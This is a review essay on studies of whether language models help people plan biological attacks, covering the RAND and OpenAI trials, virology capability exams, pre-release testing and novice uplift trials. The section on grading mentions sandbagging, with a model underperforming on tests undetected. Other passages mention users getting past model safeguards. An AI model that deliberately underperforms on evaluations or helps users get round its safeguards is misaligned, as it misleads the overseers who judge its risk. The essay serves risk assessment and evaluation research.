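The eight teams with a model averaged 3.30, which was 0.22 points below the internet-only teams. This difference was far from significant (p = 0.64). Teams with model A scored 0.12 points higher than the internet-only teams and teams with model B scored 0.56 points lower, but neither difference was significant.

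The judges didn't consider any of the 12 plans workable. The best scored 5.11 on RAND's scale, where a satisfactory plan needed a 7 and a 3 meant a plan had significant flaws and needed substantial revision.

The teams' accounts help explain the result. Model A refused many detailed questions, so its users often went back to ordinary searching. One team found that it "just saves time" and offered nothing beyond the published literature. Model B discussed the subject more readily, but its useful answers came in small pieces that users had to check for errors. Users' impressions were also a poor guide to their performance. The model B team in the first scenario said it had obtained the information it needed, but it received the lowest score of the 12.

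Mouton and colleagues suggest that a model can make work worse when the task is beyond its abilities. They cite research in which Dell'Acqua and colleagues found that management consultants who used a language model improved the quality of their work by more than 40 per cent on tasks the model could handle. On tasks it couldn't handle, consultants who used it were 19 per cent less likely to reach the right answer.

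The separate scores for biology and operations hint at one benefit. Teams with model A averaged 3.94 for operations, against 3.06 for the internet-only teams, and did at least as well in every scenario. But the p-value was 0.14, and the same teams did worse in biology. Mouton and colleagues note that they made four such comparisons, so one favourable result could easily be luck. If the effect was real, the model helped with logistics, which a test of biological knowledge would not detect.

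### How much the null result can support

With only 12 teams, the averages are imprecise. The 95 per cent confidence interval for a model's effect, calculated from the scores in the table, runs from about −1.25 to +0.80 points, so the models might have made the plans a good deal worse or somewhat better. But even a gain of 0.80 would have raised the average plan only from about 3.5 to 4.3, which on RAND's scale still means multiple flaws. The study is therefore fairly good evidence that these two models did not turn poor plans into workable ones for teams like these, though it doesn't show whether they gave a smaller benefit.

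Mouton and colleagues say that their sample was large enough to detect a change of about 1.0 point. That is roughly the smallest measured gap that would have been significant, so if the models had truly raised scores by 1.0, a study of this size would have missed it about half the time. They add that detecting a difference of 0.22 would take a sample ten times as large. That estimate looks optimistic, because if the scores were equally spread out, a gap of 0.22 would become significant only with about 16 times as many teams, or nearly 200.

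Mouton and colleagues think that differences between the people in each team probably affected the scores much more than access to a model did. There were only four internet-only teams, so one unusual team could shift their average. The one in the fourth scenario spent the first page of its plan disputing the scenario's premise, and it scored the lowest of the four. Without that team, the average would have been 3.70 and the models would have looked worse.

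Averages may also be the wrong thing to compare, because the main danger comes from a rare competent group rather than a typical one. The best and worst of the 12 plans both came from teams with a model. That could easily be chance, since twice as many teams had a model as didn't, but a study this small can't show whether a model helps the most capable users more than others.

RAND tested both models only with their safeguards on and with no extra training. The study therefore can't separate what the models didn't know from what they refused to discuss. It was a reasonable test of chatbots that people could use online in 2023, but a poor test of downloadable models without safeguards, such as the "Spicy" version of Llama 2.

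RAND also tested only planning, so the exercise couldn't measure whether a model would help someone work out why an experiment had failed. Mouton and colleagues expected the laboratory work to be harder than the planning, and noted how rarely terrorists had used biological weapons.

The result also applies only to the models of summer 2023. RAND did not measure how far they fell short, so it could not predict from the study whether the next generation would be good enough. A later RAND publication, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025), argued that newer models do increase the risk.

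### The three extra teams

Outside the main comparison, RAND had three more teams plan for the third scenario with a model. Two of them had relevant operational experience but little knowledge of biology or language models. They scored 2.12 and 1.25, the third-lowest and lowest of all 15 plans. These teams were the closest RAND came to testing the novices described in the companies' thresholds. Their scores suggest that a model couldn't make up for everything they didn't know. But no team with a similar background used only the internet, so RAND couldn't tell whether the model had helped them.

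RAND added the third team during the study, after the main teams had struggled to get useful answers. Its members were skilled with language models, including at getting past safeguards, but had no comparable experience in biology or operations. They scored 5.24, the highest of the 15, while the internet-only team in the same scenario scored 3.57. On its face, this suggests that the models could help skilled users much more.

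After studying the chat logs and consulting the team, Mouton and colleagues instead attributed its success in biology mainly to careful reading of the scientific literature. They also said that the central tactics of its plan didn't depend on the model. The team had no specialist background in biology, yet its mark for biology tied for second-highest of the 15. If this is right, determined outsiders could already learn a good deal from published papers, and restricting chatbots would have done little to stop them.

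The 5.24 is also not fully comparable with the other scores. The team started and finished late, so its plan was marked by only four judges and did not go through the formal judging process, which lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. A half-point reduction would put the team at about 4.7, below the best of the main teams but still well ahead of the others in its scenario.

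### From warning to reassurance

RAND had published an interim report on the project on 16 October 2023. In it, Mouton and colleagues wrote that language models could generate concerning text, and left the effect on real operations to future research. According to Longterm Wiki's *The AI and Biological Weapons Threat*, the models had not given explicit instructions for making a weapon but had offered guidance that could help someone plan an attack. *Could AI Be Misused to Plan Biological Attacks?* (2023), RAND's newsletter the next day, cautioned that the institute didn't yet know whether the models added anything to the harmful information already online.

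Readers could easily miss that caution in the coverage. *AIs could help plan biological attacks, research finds*, published by the IET, a British engineering institution, presented the interim report as a warning and gave examples of the models' answers.

RAND gave almost the opposite message in January in another issue of the newsletter, *Does AI Increase the Operational Risk of Biological Attacks?* (2024). It wrote that existing models were "not capable of helping to facilitate or plan such an attack", and that this suggested they did not increase the operational risk of an attack by a non-state group. DailyAI found it comforting that no team had produced a workable plan, but also quoted Mouton's warning that future models might close the knowledge gap.

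At least two of the conversations with models that RAND had publicised in October reappear in the January report. There, Mouton and colleagues call such answers "unfortunate" rather than harmful, because similar information was readily available online. The January report also added a comparison with teams that had only the internet. Nobody had reported such a baseline in October, so it was too early then to treat disturbing answers as a sign of added danger. The comparison found no significant difference, but this did not prove that the models were safe.

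RAND made a stronger claim in its newsletter than Mouton and colleagues did in the report, where they wrote that their results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk". But they also concluded that attack planning was beyond the models' abilities, which the scores alone cannot support. They also drew on the chat logs, where they found no answer that had given a team an important advantage. However, many of the difficulties in the logs came from refusals, which show little about the models' knowledge.

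By April 2024, people were using the change of tone to argue about policy. *The Shift in Rhetoric on AI and Biothreats* (2024), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, called it a reminder of the pitfalls of premature regulation. This is a fair criticism of people who had treated the demonstrations of 2023 as proof of danger. But results from 12 teams using models from the previous summer were too little evidence to conclude that future models needed no attention.

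### OpenAI's trial of GPT-4

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* came out on 31 January 2024, six days after RAND's final report. It describes a trial with 100 people. Half were biologists with PhDs and professional laboratory experience, and half were students who had taken at least one university biology course. OpenAI randomly assigned 25 people in each group to use only the internet and 25 to use GPT-4 as well. Participants worked alone in supervised sessions of up to five hours, and typically took about three.

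Every participant completed five research tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat. Gryphon Scientific wrote the tasks and based each on a different biological agent, so that nobody could combine the answers into a plan for a particular weapon. A Gryphon expert scored the answers from 1 to 10 without knowing who had used GPT-4, and a second expert confirmed the scores. Accuracy measured whether an answer included all the key steps, and completeness measured whether it gave the practical details needed to carry them out. OpenAI also recorded how original the answers were, how long they took and how difficult participants found the tasks.

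OpenAI gave the experts a research version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students used the ordinary version with its safeguards. The experts' results are therefore a better test of the information GPT-4 could provide than anything in RAND's study. But any difference between the experts' and students' results might come from either the participants' training or the version they used.

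With GPT-4, the experts' average score rose by 0.88 points for accuracy and 0.82 for completeness. The students' scores rose by 0.25 and 0.41. None of these differences was significant after OpenAI corrected for the number of tests it had run. GPT-4 did not save people time, make the tasks feel easier or lead to more original answers. OpenAI treated an accuracy score of at least 8 out of 10 as a level of increased concern. More people with GPT-4 reached this level on almost every task, but those differences weren't significant either.

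OpenAI doubted that the gain in completeness was real. GPT-4 tends to write long answers, whereas someone searching the internet may find a relevant detail and not write it down.

Other features of the trial may have made GPT-4 seem less useful than it was. The model couldn't browse the web or use data analysis tools, and a few people who had access to it never used it. Students spent some time trying to get past its safeguards. On two of the five tasks, students with GPT-4 did about as well as experts who had only the internet. OpenAI cautioned against drawing strong conclusions from this because the students were older and better educated than it had intended.

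OpenAI was also surprised by how much dangerous information, including detailed methods and troubleshooting advice, people could find with a quick search and without GPT-4. Georgetown's CSET, another Open Philanthropy grantee, had written in December 2023 that "Biorisk is already possible without AI, even for non-experts", according to *GPT-4 only makes it slightly easier to create a bioweapon, OpenAI says* (Anders, 2024). Bioterrorism had nevertheless been rare, so OpenAI inferred that the main obstacle was more likely something other than information, such as laboratory access or practical expertise. 1a3orn's "Propaganda or Science" had raised the same possibility three months earlier.

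### The argument over significance

OpenAI compared people with and without GPT-4 on five measures and five tasks, separately for experts and students, which makes 50 possible tests. If GPT-4 made no difference, two or three of the 50 p-values would still fall by chance below 0.05, the usual cut-off for significance. OpenAI guarded against this with a Bonferroni correction, which divides the cut-off by the number of tests. For 50 tests, the cut-off would be 0.001.

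The correction also makes real effects much harder to detect. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the difference would have been statistically significant if it had tested only total accuracy, which would not have required the correction.

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, argued that the correction was the wrong choice and had led OpenAI to understate the risk, probably by accident. The correction is useful when researchers search through many unrelated comparisons without a clear hypothesis, but he wrote that OpenAI had an obvious question from the start, which was whether a language model made people more accurate. Nine of the ten comparisons he looked at favoured GPT-4, including all five for the experts. He put the odds of all five doing so by luck at 1 in 32.

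Marcus is right that total accuracy was the natural main test, but some of his other evidence is weaker. The 1-in-32 figure is correct only if the results on the five tasks were independent, like coin tosses. The same experts did all five, so if those with GPT-4 happened to be more able, they would tend to do better on every task. Marcus also pointed out that on one task 4 of the 25 experts with GPT-4 reached the level of concern, compared with 1 of the 25 without it, but chance would produce a gap this large, in either direction, about a third of the time.

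OpenAI's own reasoning also counts against such a strict correction. OpenAI argued that in tests for dangerous abilities, missing a real effect may be much worse than raising a false alarm, and that common statistical methods mainly guard against false alarms. It took its results as a sign that the unrestricted GPT-4 might help experts find information about biological threats, even though none of the results had met the threshold for statistical significance.

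OpenAI's trial seems to give moderate evidence that GPT-4 without safeguards helped trained biologists write somewhat more accurate answers. It gives much weaker evidence about the students, who were closer to the novices in the companies' thresholds. It also can't show how much the help would matter, because a gain of 0.88 points on a written task doesn't translate into a probability that someone could make a weapon. OpenAI acknowledged that it was not yet clear what increase in access to information would be dangerous, even though its new framework already had a threshold for help to novices.

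The two studies' results are more compatible than their conclusions suggest. RAND's scores did not rule out a small benefit, and its models often refused to help. OpenAI's larger trial found signs of a small benefit, mostly among people whose model did not refuse. OpenAI offered this difference in refusals as one possible explanation for the differing results, along with its larger sample, its different tasks and marking, and its use of individuals instead of teams.

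The studies were not entirely independent, though. Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy, had helped RAND design its exercise, and two of RAND's eight judges were affiliated with Gryphon. For OpenAI's study, Gryphon wrote the tasks, designed the marking scheme and marked the answers, and its executive chair, Rocco Casagrande, co-wrote the paper. Any mistake in Gryphon's view of what makes a biological attack feasible could therefore have affected both results.

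### Walsh's criticism

In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that March, Matthew Walsh (2024) argued that RAND and OpenAI might both have overstated their conclusions. RAND had announced that language models did not increase the risk of a biological attack by a non-state group, but it studied only planning. OpenAI had written that GPT-4 gave at most a mild improvement in the accuracy of "biological threat creation", but it measured only how well people could gather information. Semafor also confused the two in its headline on OpenAI's trial, which said that GPT-4 made creating a bioweapon only slightly easier.

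Walsh also questioned how both studies scored written work. In OpenAI's trial, someone who missed an early step received no credit for the steps that depended on it, so a person who made one early mistake and got the rest right might score about the same as someone who knew nothing. This could hide useful knowledge, but it could also exaggerate GPT-4's effect, because correcting one early mistake would earn the marks for everything that followed. In RAND's study, two plans could receive the same score for very different reasons. Mouton and colleagues recognised this problem and proposed dividing the marks into more detailed categories.

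Other researchers also couldn't check RAND's result on the same models, because RAND had not named them. Walsh's objection that OpenAI tested only one scenario is less convincing, since OpenAI describes five tasks about different agents and processes.

Marcus's main criticism is right, but it applies equally to alarming results. If a study of written plans can't show that a model is safe, it can't show that the model makes an attack more likely either. He worried that GPT-4 might help a malicious expert create a deadly pathogen. Even if the gain in accuracy was real, OpenAI's trial did not test whether any of the experts could have made such a pathogen.

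Walsh also thought it was difficult to decide who should do this research. A company that tests its own product has a conflict of interest, while an outside institute may not get access to unreleased versions. OpenAI could test a version of GPT-4 without safeguards, but according to Anders, Gizmodo suspected that the company wanted to ease policymakers' concerns. RAND had less reason to protect the models' developers, but it tested only versions with safeguards.

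In December 2024, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, a review of the available research, concluded that the evidence did not support popular concerns about AI and biological weapons. This reasonably described the published evidence on the models of the time, though the two trials could easily have missed a moderate effect. The review recommended that researchers study every step in developing and using a harmful biological agent, including how language models and specialised biological tools might affect each one.

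Larger trials could have given a clearer answer, but both organisations faced obstacles to running them. Mouton and colleagues wanted more teams, scenarios and models, and suggested saving time by giving participants basic information in advance and having the judges meet only about major disagreements. OpenAI faced high costs for security and participants' time, and it also limited its trial to 100 people for safety reasons, since each participant would learn about creating biological threats. The number of people with this knowledge would keep growing as OpenAI and other companies repeated such trials for new models.

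## Tests of what the models know

Companies can avoid the cost and security problems of trials like RAND's and OpenAI's by giving the model itself an exam. By November 2026, the best models had scored almost three times as high as expert virologists on one difficult exam about laboratory work. This is strong evidence that the models know a great deal of practical biology, but much weaker evidence that they would enable a novice to make a weapon.

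### The Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, released in 2025, is one of the exams companies use most. It covers laboratory methods and experiments that have gone wrong. Virologists wrote and reviewed the questions and left out explicitly hazardous material, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which presents a new AI model's results. Of the 279 questions, 172 require the model to interpret an image.

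The writers also looked for questions whose answers people couldn't find online, according to *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025), the research group Epoch AI's review of companies' tests. Many of the questions depend on tacit knowledge.

In 2025, Götting and colleagues reported results from a virology test they had developed. To set a baseline, they gave virologists questions from their own specialities and let them use the internet. The virologists averaged 22.1 per cent, and the best model at the time outperformed 94 per cent of them.

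The experts' scores were so low partly because of the marking. Each question comes with a list of statements, and a person or model earns credit only for picking out every true statement and no false ones. Suppose each question has five statements. Someone who guessed at each statement would get the whole question right about 3 per cent of the time. Someone who judged each statement correctly three times in four would score only about 24 per cent (0.75 to the power of 5), close to the experts' average. A model that scored 61 per cent, roughly the current record, would judge about 91 per cent of the statements correctly.

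On these assumptions, the gap between the experts and the model is much smaller on individual statements than in their overall scores. Strict marking may still be realistic, because one wrong decision can ruin an experiment.

The bigger problem is that the expert who wrote the question has already noticed that something is wrong and chosen which details to mention. A novice with a failed experiment would have to do both before a model could help, and might leave out the detail that mattered. Because the exam gives models good descriptions of problems, it doesn't measure how well they would help someone who can't give one.

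The 94 per cent figure also compares the model with individual virologists. Members of a team could divide the questions and correct one another's mistakes, so Open Philanthropy's small March 2025 grant to measure how groups of experts score was a sensible use of money.

### SecureBio's assessment of GPT-6.2 Astra

SecureBio now uses the test to assess companies' models before release. It received access to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026, gave OpenAI its first findings four days later and delivered its final report on 13 November. OpenAI released the model on 17 November. SecureBio published a summary, *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), on 2 December.

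SecureBio tested several variants of the same model with different safeguards, including one with no biological safeguards. It used exams, longer tasks that the model had to do on its own, a test of which requests the model refused, and questioning by SecureBio's own virologists. OpenAI suggested ways to get the best performance out of the model, but SecureBio chose the methods.

The results were mixed, and SecureBio saw no clear jump in biological ability. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61 per cent on the Virology Capabilities Test, compared with 21.6 per cent for experts. Its score was about 3 points above the record of 57.8 per cent that GPT-6 Astra set in September, and level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at the top of SecureBio's chart. GPT-6.2 Astra also did slightly better than GPT-6 Astra on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, which covers pathogens that biosecurity experts chose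 for their potential use as weapons.

It did worse on two other exams, one on molecular biology and the other, World-Class Biology, on highly specialised knowledge. OpenAI's scores on World-Class Biology have now fallen twice in a row. OpenAI reported in September that GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 67.6 per cent and GPT-6 Astra 61.6 per cent, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored lower still.

With 279 questions, a score of 61 per cent estimates how the model would do on similar questions to within about 6 points either way. SecureBio ran the test at least ten times for each model, which evens out the variation between runs but can't make up for the limited number of questions. The comparison between the two models is somewhat more precise than this margin suggests, because both answered the same questions. Even so, a gain of 3 points is weak evidence of a real improvement in virology, whereas chance can't explain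 a lead of almost 40 points over the experts.

Models might also score well by picking up hints in the wording of the answers. SecureBio has written a second version of the virology test that is harder to pass using such hints. GPT-6 Astra scored 57.7 per cent on it, almost the same as on the original, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61 per cent on both. If the models had relied heavily on the hints that the new version removes, their scores should have dropped.

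The published scores leave out any question a model refused to answer, so they are estimates of what the model knows. An ordinary user would get less help because safeguards would block some requests.

On the longer tasks, GPT-6.2 Astra had to rebuild published biological AI tools using only the scientific papers describing them. The variant without safeguards reached between 77.9 and 106.6 per cent of the published performance, depending on the task, so it beat the original tool at least once. In September the equivalent version of GPT-6 Astra had averaged 83 per cent over six tasks, and GPT-5.6 Sol 69 per cent. These tasks are closer to real work than exams are, although the work is programming rather than laboratory biology. In its April assessment of GPT-5.5, SecureBio likewise found the longer tasks less conclusive than its exams, on which the model had outscored every human expert.

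SecureBio also found a weakness in the safeguards of an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra, and OpenAI fixed it before release. This is one of the clearest documented cases of an Open Philanthropy grantee changing what an AI company did. But the finding concerned how well a safeguard worked, not whether OpenAI should treat biology as a leading danger.

Such an assessment still depends on the cooperation of OpenAI, which decides when testing begins and which versions SecureBio receives. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* presents results for a version "stated to be the representative launch candidate", which suggests that SecureBio was relying on OpenAI's word. SecureBio follows a published standard for independent testing, which partly addresses the worry about its income from OpenAI and OpenAI's foundation, but following the standard doesn't give it more time with a model.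 Four days is enough to run a set of exams but far too short for a trial with volunteers.

### OpenAI's own tests

OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra a High rating for biological and chemical dangers, the same as GPT-6 Astra. In OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the tests for the High threshold are about whether the model can help novices with known pathogens, and those for the Critical threshold are about whether it can help experts with new ones.

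Most of OpenAI's High tests involve troubleshooting because the company expects that a novice would need repeated advice, tailored to whatever had just gone wrong. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), published on 30 October for a model designed for the life sciences, lists the biological tests the company was using less than three weeks before it released GPT-6.2. They include questions about faulty laboratory procedures, a second troubleshooting exam, a test of knowledge relevant to biological risk, and virology questions in the style of SecureBio's.

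The other four tests on that list correspond to the Critical threshold and are mainly about prediction. In two, the model has to predict how changes will affect a protein or the shell of a virus. The other two are about how viruses enter cells and how viruses that infect bacteria evolve. A model that predicted accurately could reduce the repeated testing that Montague considered the main obstacle to an engineered pandemic. But it would have to predict how a pathogen spreads between people, which is much harder than predicting what one protein does.

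*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz 2026) notes that in OpenAI's results, the new model scored slightly lower on the tests for the High rating and slightly higher overall on those for the Critical rating. Mowshowitz doubted that the model deserved a Critical rating in biology, but he wasn't certain. The decline didn't change the High rating, and under a precautionary rule it shouldn't have, because a slightly lower score on a troubleshooting exam doesn't rule out meaningful help to novices.

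OpenAI also tried several new tests that don't yet count towards a rating. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes four of them:

- In Bio-Probe, the model estimates how likely an experiment is to support a hypothesis. Seven academics supplied 21 results from 2025 and 2026 that they hadn't made public.
- In EUREKA-Bench, the model invents methods for prediction tasks in biology. OpenAI grades the accuracy and the originality of each method separately.
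- Sequitur Research, an outside group, had the model run several weeks of simulated laboratory work on harmless organisms, including recovering from mistakes, with no human guidance once it had started.
- Two experts in pandemic science questioned a version without safeguards to see whether it would suggest new biological threats.

Bio-Probe's use of unpublished results is a good way to avoid testing a model on questions or answers from its training data, a common problem with exams. But its 21 results are too few to measure small improvements. The laboratory simulation assumes an advanced, well-equipped facility, so it doesn't represent a novice in a makeshift laboratory, and OpenAI has not yet set a threshold for a worrying result.

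The two experts found that the model "shows weakness in our tests of open-ended biological threat ideation". It struggled to combine known ideas into original threats. This is some of the most direct evidence that current models lack an ability OpenAI worries about, but it comes from only two people, who used short, open-ended questions to imitate an attacker without specialised knowledge. The Critical threshold concerns experts, who could ask better questions and build on a partly useful answer. OpenAI has kept the details secret for safety reasons, so outsiders can't judge how thoroughly the two tested the model.

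### Grading and honest effort

The tests that a computer can mark most easily are often the least realistic. An attacker would want a written explanation, which may be mostly right, dangerously incomplete, or wrong but confidently worded. Experts can judge such answers, but they are slow and expensive, and they may disagree about the same answer. RAND has therefore studied automated grading, in which a language model marks the answers. This would let testers use open-ended questions on many models, as long as the grader's marks agreed closely with those of human experts. However, the grader could make the same mistake as the model being tested and give a wrong answer full marks.

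OpenAI has had a similar difficulty with one of its biology tests for GPT-6 Astra, which used predictions from BPNet, an older AI program, as the correct answers. OpenAI expects that as models improve, it will become harder to tell whether a higher score reflects better knowledge of biology or better imitation of BPNet's mistakes. The company now wants to rely more on tests whose answers come from laboratory experiments.

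Scores on all these tests also depend on the model trying to do well. Mowshowitz worries that a model might recognise a test and deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. His concern was general, and he didn't point to any suspicious biology result. There is some evidence to support it. In September OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could underperform without its monitors noticing when researchers instructed it to, and Mowshowitz reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. Nobody has shown that either model held back on a biology exam. If one had, its scores would be too low, and the small decline on the High tests would be even less reassuring.

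RAND has also worked on AI-enabled biological tools, the specialised programs that Sandbrink distinguished from chatbots. Many of these tools don't answer questions, so an exam for a chatbot can't assess them directly. Testing is rare outside the large companies. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* covers 1,196 models and finds that only 2.5 per cent have a documented risk assessment, and that the developers of 2.3 per cent report running tests related to risk. These figures show that general-purpose models receive much more attention, though they don't prove that developers are neglecting serious dangers, since many of the specialised tools may be harmless. The difference in attention persists even though GPT-6.2 Astra can now rebuild some specialised tools from published papers.

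### What a high score means

In June 2025, soon after Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards, Ho and Berg reviewed how eight AI companies tested for biological risk. Question-and-answer exams made up about 40 per cent of Anthropic's biological tests, half of OpenAI's and 80 per cent of Google DeepMind's. In early 2023 most models scored below human experts on such exams. By the time of the review they clearly outscored the experts and were close to full marks on most of the exams.

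Ho and Berg considered SecureBio's virology test much more informative than the other two common tests. The first, LAB-Bench, covers general biology research. One part tests whether models can find errors inserted into published laboratory procedures, but an attacker could download the correct procedure. The second, WMDP, consists of multiple-choice questions about dangerous subjects and often resembles a science quiz. Its designers mainly wanted to help researchers remove hazardous knowledge from models. Ho and Berg's preference for SecureBio's test isn't fully independent, since they thank Götting, who helped develop it, and SecureBio's Seth Donoughe for comments, but their reasons are easy to check against the questions.

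A low score is more useful than a high one, since a model that can't answer basic questions about laboratory work is unlikely to help anyone much, and a company can release it with little further testing. Ho and Berg call high scores highly ambiguous, because real work includes complications that exams leave out. They took the danger more seriously when models beat experts on a hard test of tacit knowledge, but remained sceptical of inferring uplift from multiple-choice results.

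This is why exams have become less useful as models have improved. In 2023 a poor result could still have settled whether a particular model could help a novice succeed. The best model outscored the experts on SecureBio's test in 2025, and a rise from 58 to 61 per cent gives a company almost no new information about whether a novice could succeed. The tests remain useful for comparing companies, since everyone can give the same questions to every model, and for showing when a cheaper or freely downloadable model catches up with the leading ones.

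Companies often disclosed too little about their other tests for the results to be interpreted. For one trial of Claude Opus 4, Anthropic set its threshold for serious concern at five times the performance of people using only the internet. Those people scored 25 per cent, which would put the threshold at 125 per cent, and Anthropic didn't explain whether a score above 100 was possible. Ho and Berg accepted that companies have to keep some details secret, but thought safety couldn't justify leaving out the range of a scale.

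Ho and Berg also noted that a company has a reason to test weakly or report too little, because an alarming result could force it to add safeguards that annoy its customers. The amount of testing varied widely between companies. Anthropic reported ten biological tests for Claude Opus 4, while OpenAI reported four for its o3 and o4-mini models. At that time, they found no information on whether xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek had tested for biological risk.

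Ho and Berg concluded that the tests gave no strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to develop biological weapons. They still thought Anthropic was largely justified in activating its safeguards, because the tests made the danger plausible and couldn't rule it out. That justification depends on a precautionary rule like Anthropic's.

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, the December 2024 review, is more sceptical of such tests. It recommends that policymakers focus on more accurate threat models and realistic, properly controlled experiments, and avoid requiring companies to run assessments that nobody has validated. A law that required a certain exam score could easily reward companies for training models to avoid particular questions.

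SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* ranks kinds of evidence, with theoretical arguments at the bottom. It accepts that studies of what people achieve with and without AI would be the strongest evidence, but gives tests of the models a "specific and important position". SecureBio earns money from such tests, which lends some weight to its view that another kind of evidence is better. *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals* adds that SecureBio designs each test to measure one specific ability. A set of such tests can show which parts of a task a model knows about, but not whether a person would get through all the parts in order, because a single failure anywhere could stop them.

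### Brent and McKelvey's dialogues

Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue in *Contemporary AI foundation models increase biological weapons risk* that existing assessments underestimate the danger. They held dialogues with three 2024 models, Llama 3.1 405B, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, about producing a known virus from synthetic DNA. They report that the models gave accurate guidance, and conclude that such models can already help motivated people develop biological weapons. RAND published this argument in December 2025 in a series of policy perspectives.

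The dialogues had no internet-only comparison group, so they can't overturn RAND's experiment. Brent and McKelvey showed what models could explain, but not how much of it a determined person could have learned from published papers. They could also judge whether an answer was right, which a novice often can't do.

The two results are compatible. The dialogues used newer models than the experiment, and it is quite possible that the older models gave no significant help with planning but the newer ones would. Testing this would require repeating the experiment with newer models and an internet-only group.

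Brent and McKelvey also argue that relying on tacit knowledge as a barrier creates a false sense of security. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who, without formal expertise, did complex chemical work to make explosives for an attack in 2011. They also take earlier efforts to write down the steps for constructing viruses as a sign that text can convey much of what a person needs. From these cases they draw a list of "elements of success", such as getting materials and carrying out procedures, that a language model can describe.

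The Norwegian case shows that a motivated amateur can sometimes complete difficult technical work. But he made explosives, and growing a virus may be harder to learn. A single success also doesn't show how many others tried and failed. The case partly undermines the claim about AI, because he managed without a language model, which suggests that a sufficiently determined person could already learn enough from other sources. If tacit knowledge matters less than sceptics think, biological attacks are a greater danger in general, but a model's contribution might still be small.

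Brent and McKelvey also propose better exams, built around the whole sequence of a project to show which elements of success a model could and couldn't supply. These would improve on exams that sample unconnected questions. But they would still measure the quality of the guidance, whereas the tacit-knowledge dispute is about whether a novice who has good guidance can carry it out in a laboratory.

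## Trials with novices, 2025 to 2026

Three trials published in 2025 and 2026 tested what novices could do with models of about the same generation, rather than testing the models alone as exams do, with very different results. Novices with a model wrote much better plans and answered far more biology questions than novices with only the internet, but they were no more likely to finish the work in a laboratory. The laboratory trial was too small to rule out a doubling of the success rate, but its results suggest that gains in laboratory work are unlikely to be as large as those in written tasks.

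### Anthropic's trial of written plans

The trial behind Anthropic's ASL-3 decision in May 2025 was small. Anthropic recruited people through two outside firms, put them in groups of 8 to 10, and gave them up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only the internet, while the other groups also had a version of Claude without safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans on how well they addressed the key steps.

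The control group scored 25 per cent on average, people with Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42 per cent, and people with Claude Opus 4 scored 63 per cent. Anthropic put the uplift at 1.70 times for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 times for Opus 4, compared with 1.53 times for the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 after Deloitte applied its updated marking scheme. Every participant still made at least one critical mistake, so Opus 4 seems to have helped people write better plans that would still have failed.

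Anthropic had decided that an uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable, and that 5 times or more would add significant risk. Opus 4's result was just below the lower limit, which Anthropic considered too close to rule out the need for ASL-3 safeguards. That was reasonable with so few people. Anthropic reported average scores for the control and Opus 4 groups, each plus or minus 13 points. If the 13 points are the spread of individual scores, and each group had nine people, the 95 per cent interval for the uplift is roughly 1.7 to 3.7 times. If they are the uncertainty in the average, the interval is much wider. Both intervals include values above 2.8, and a precautionary rule requires the whole interval to be below the limit.

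The limits are harder to defend. Ho and Berg couldn't tell where they came from. Anthropic acknowledged that a written exercise is a much weaker test than a real attempt, which also requires materials, practical skill and persistence, but it used a similar limit for the written exercise to be conservative.

Anthropic's other results were mixed. Opus 4 beat the experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, one fewer than two earlier Claude models and well below Anthropic's threshold of 27. On one of two long virology tasks, which SecureBio had helped to develop, Opus 4 scored 0.83, above the 0.80 that Anthropic treated as a sign of needing ASL-3 safeguards. SecureBio, an Open Philanthropy grantee, thus supplied some of the evidence for the decision, but Anthropic's own trial, marked by a commercial consultancy, also supported it.

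Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) presents the company's trials as an important update to an earlier experiment with a similar design, evidently RAND's, which had found no significant difference. Models had certainly improved in the two years between the studies. But RAND's teams also used models with safeguards and lost a lot of time to refusals, a problem Anthropic's participants did not have. Still, neither RAND's judges nor Deloitte found a plan that would have worked.

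Few outsiders could compare this result with those of other companies. *Human uplift trials* (2025), part of a comparison of seven AI developers by the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, lists a trial for Anthropic and none for the other six. It apparently covers only recent models, because OpenAI ran its GPT-4 trial in 2023 and Meta ran one for Llama 3.

The best independent support comes from the British government. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, non-experts who used leading models to write instructions for a virology procedure had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible version (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9), compared with people with only the internet. The institute scored the instructions on a ten-point scale and had some carried out in a laboratory to check that the scores were realistic.

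Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so multiplying the odds by 4.7 multiplies the success rate by less than that. If 20 per cent of the internet group had written feasible instructions, 4.7 times the odds would mean a success rate of 54 per cent, which is 2.7 times as high. That would be close to Anthropic's figure for Opus 4, though the tasks and marking were different.

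### The Scale AI and SecureBio study

In February 2026 Scale AI, which supplies data and tests to AI developers, published a broader study with SecureBio. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) used eight sets of tasks that people could do entirely on a computer. Ten people without scientific backgrounds answered the exam questions over two months, alternating between having models and having only the internet. Another 47 people, who had scientific backgrounds and some programming experience, did longer tasks that could take up to 13 hours. Most did a single task, with or without models.

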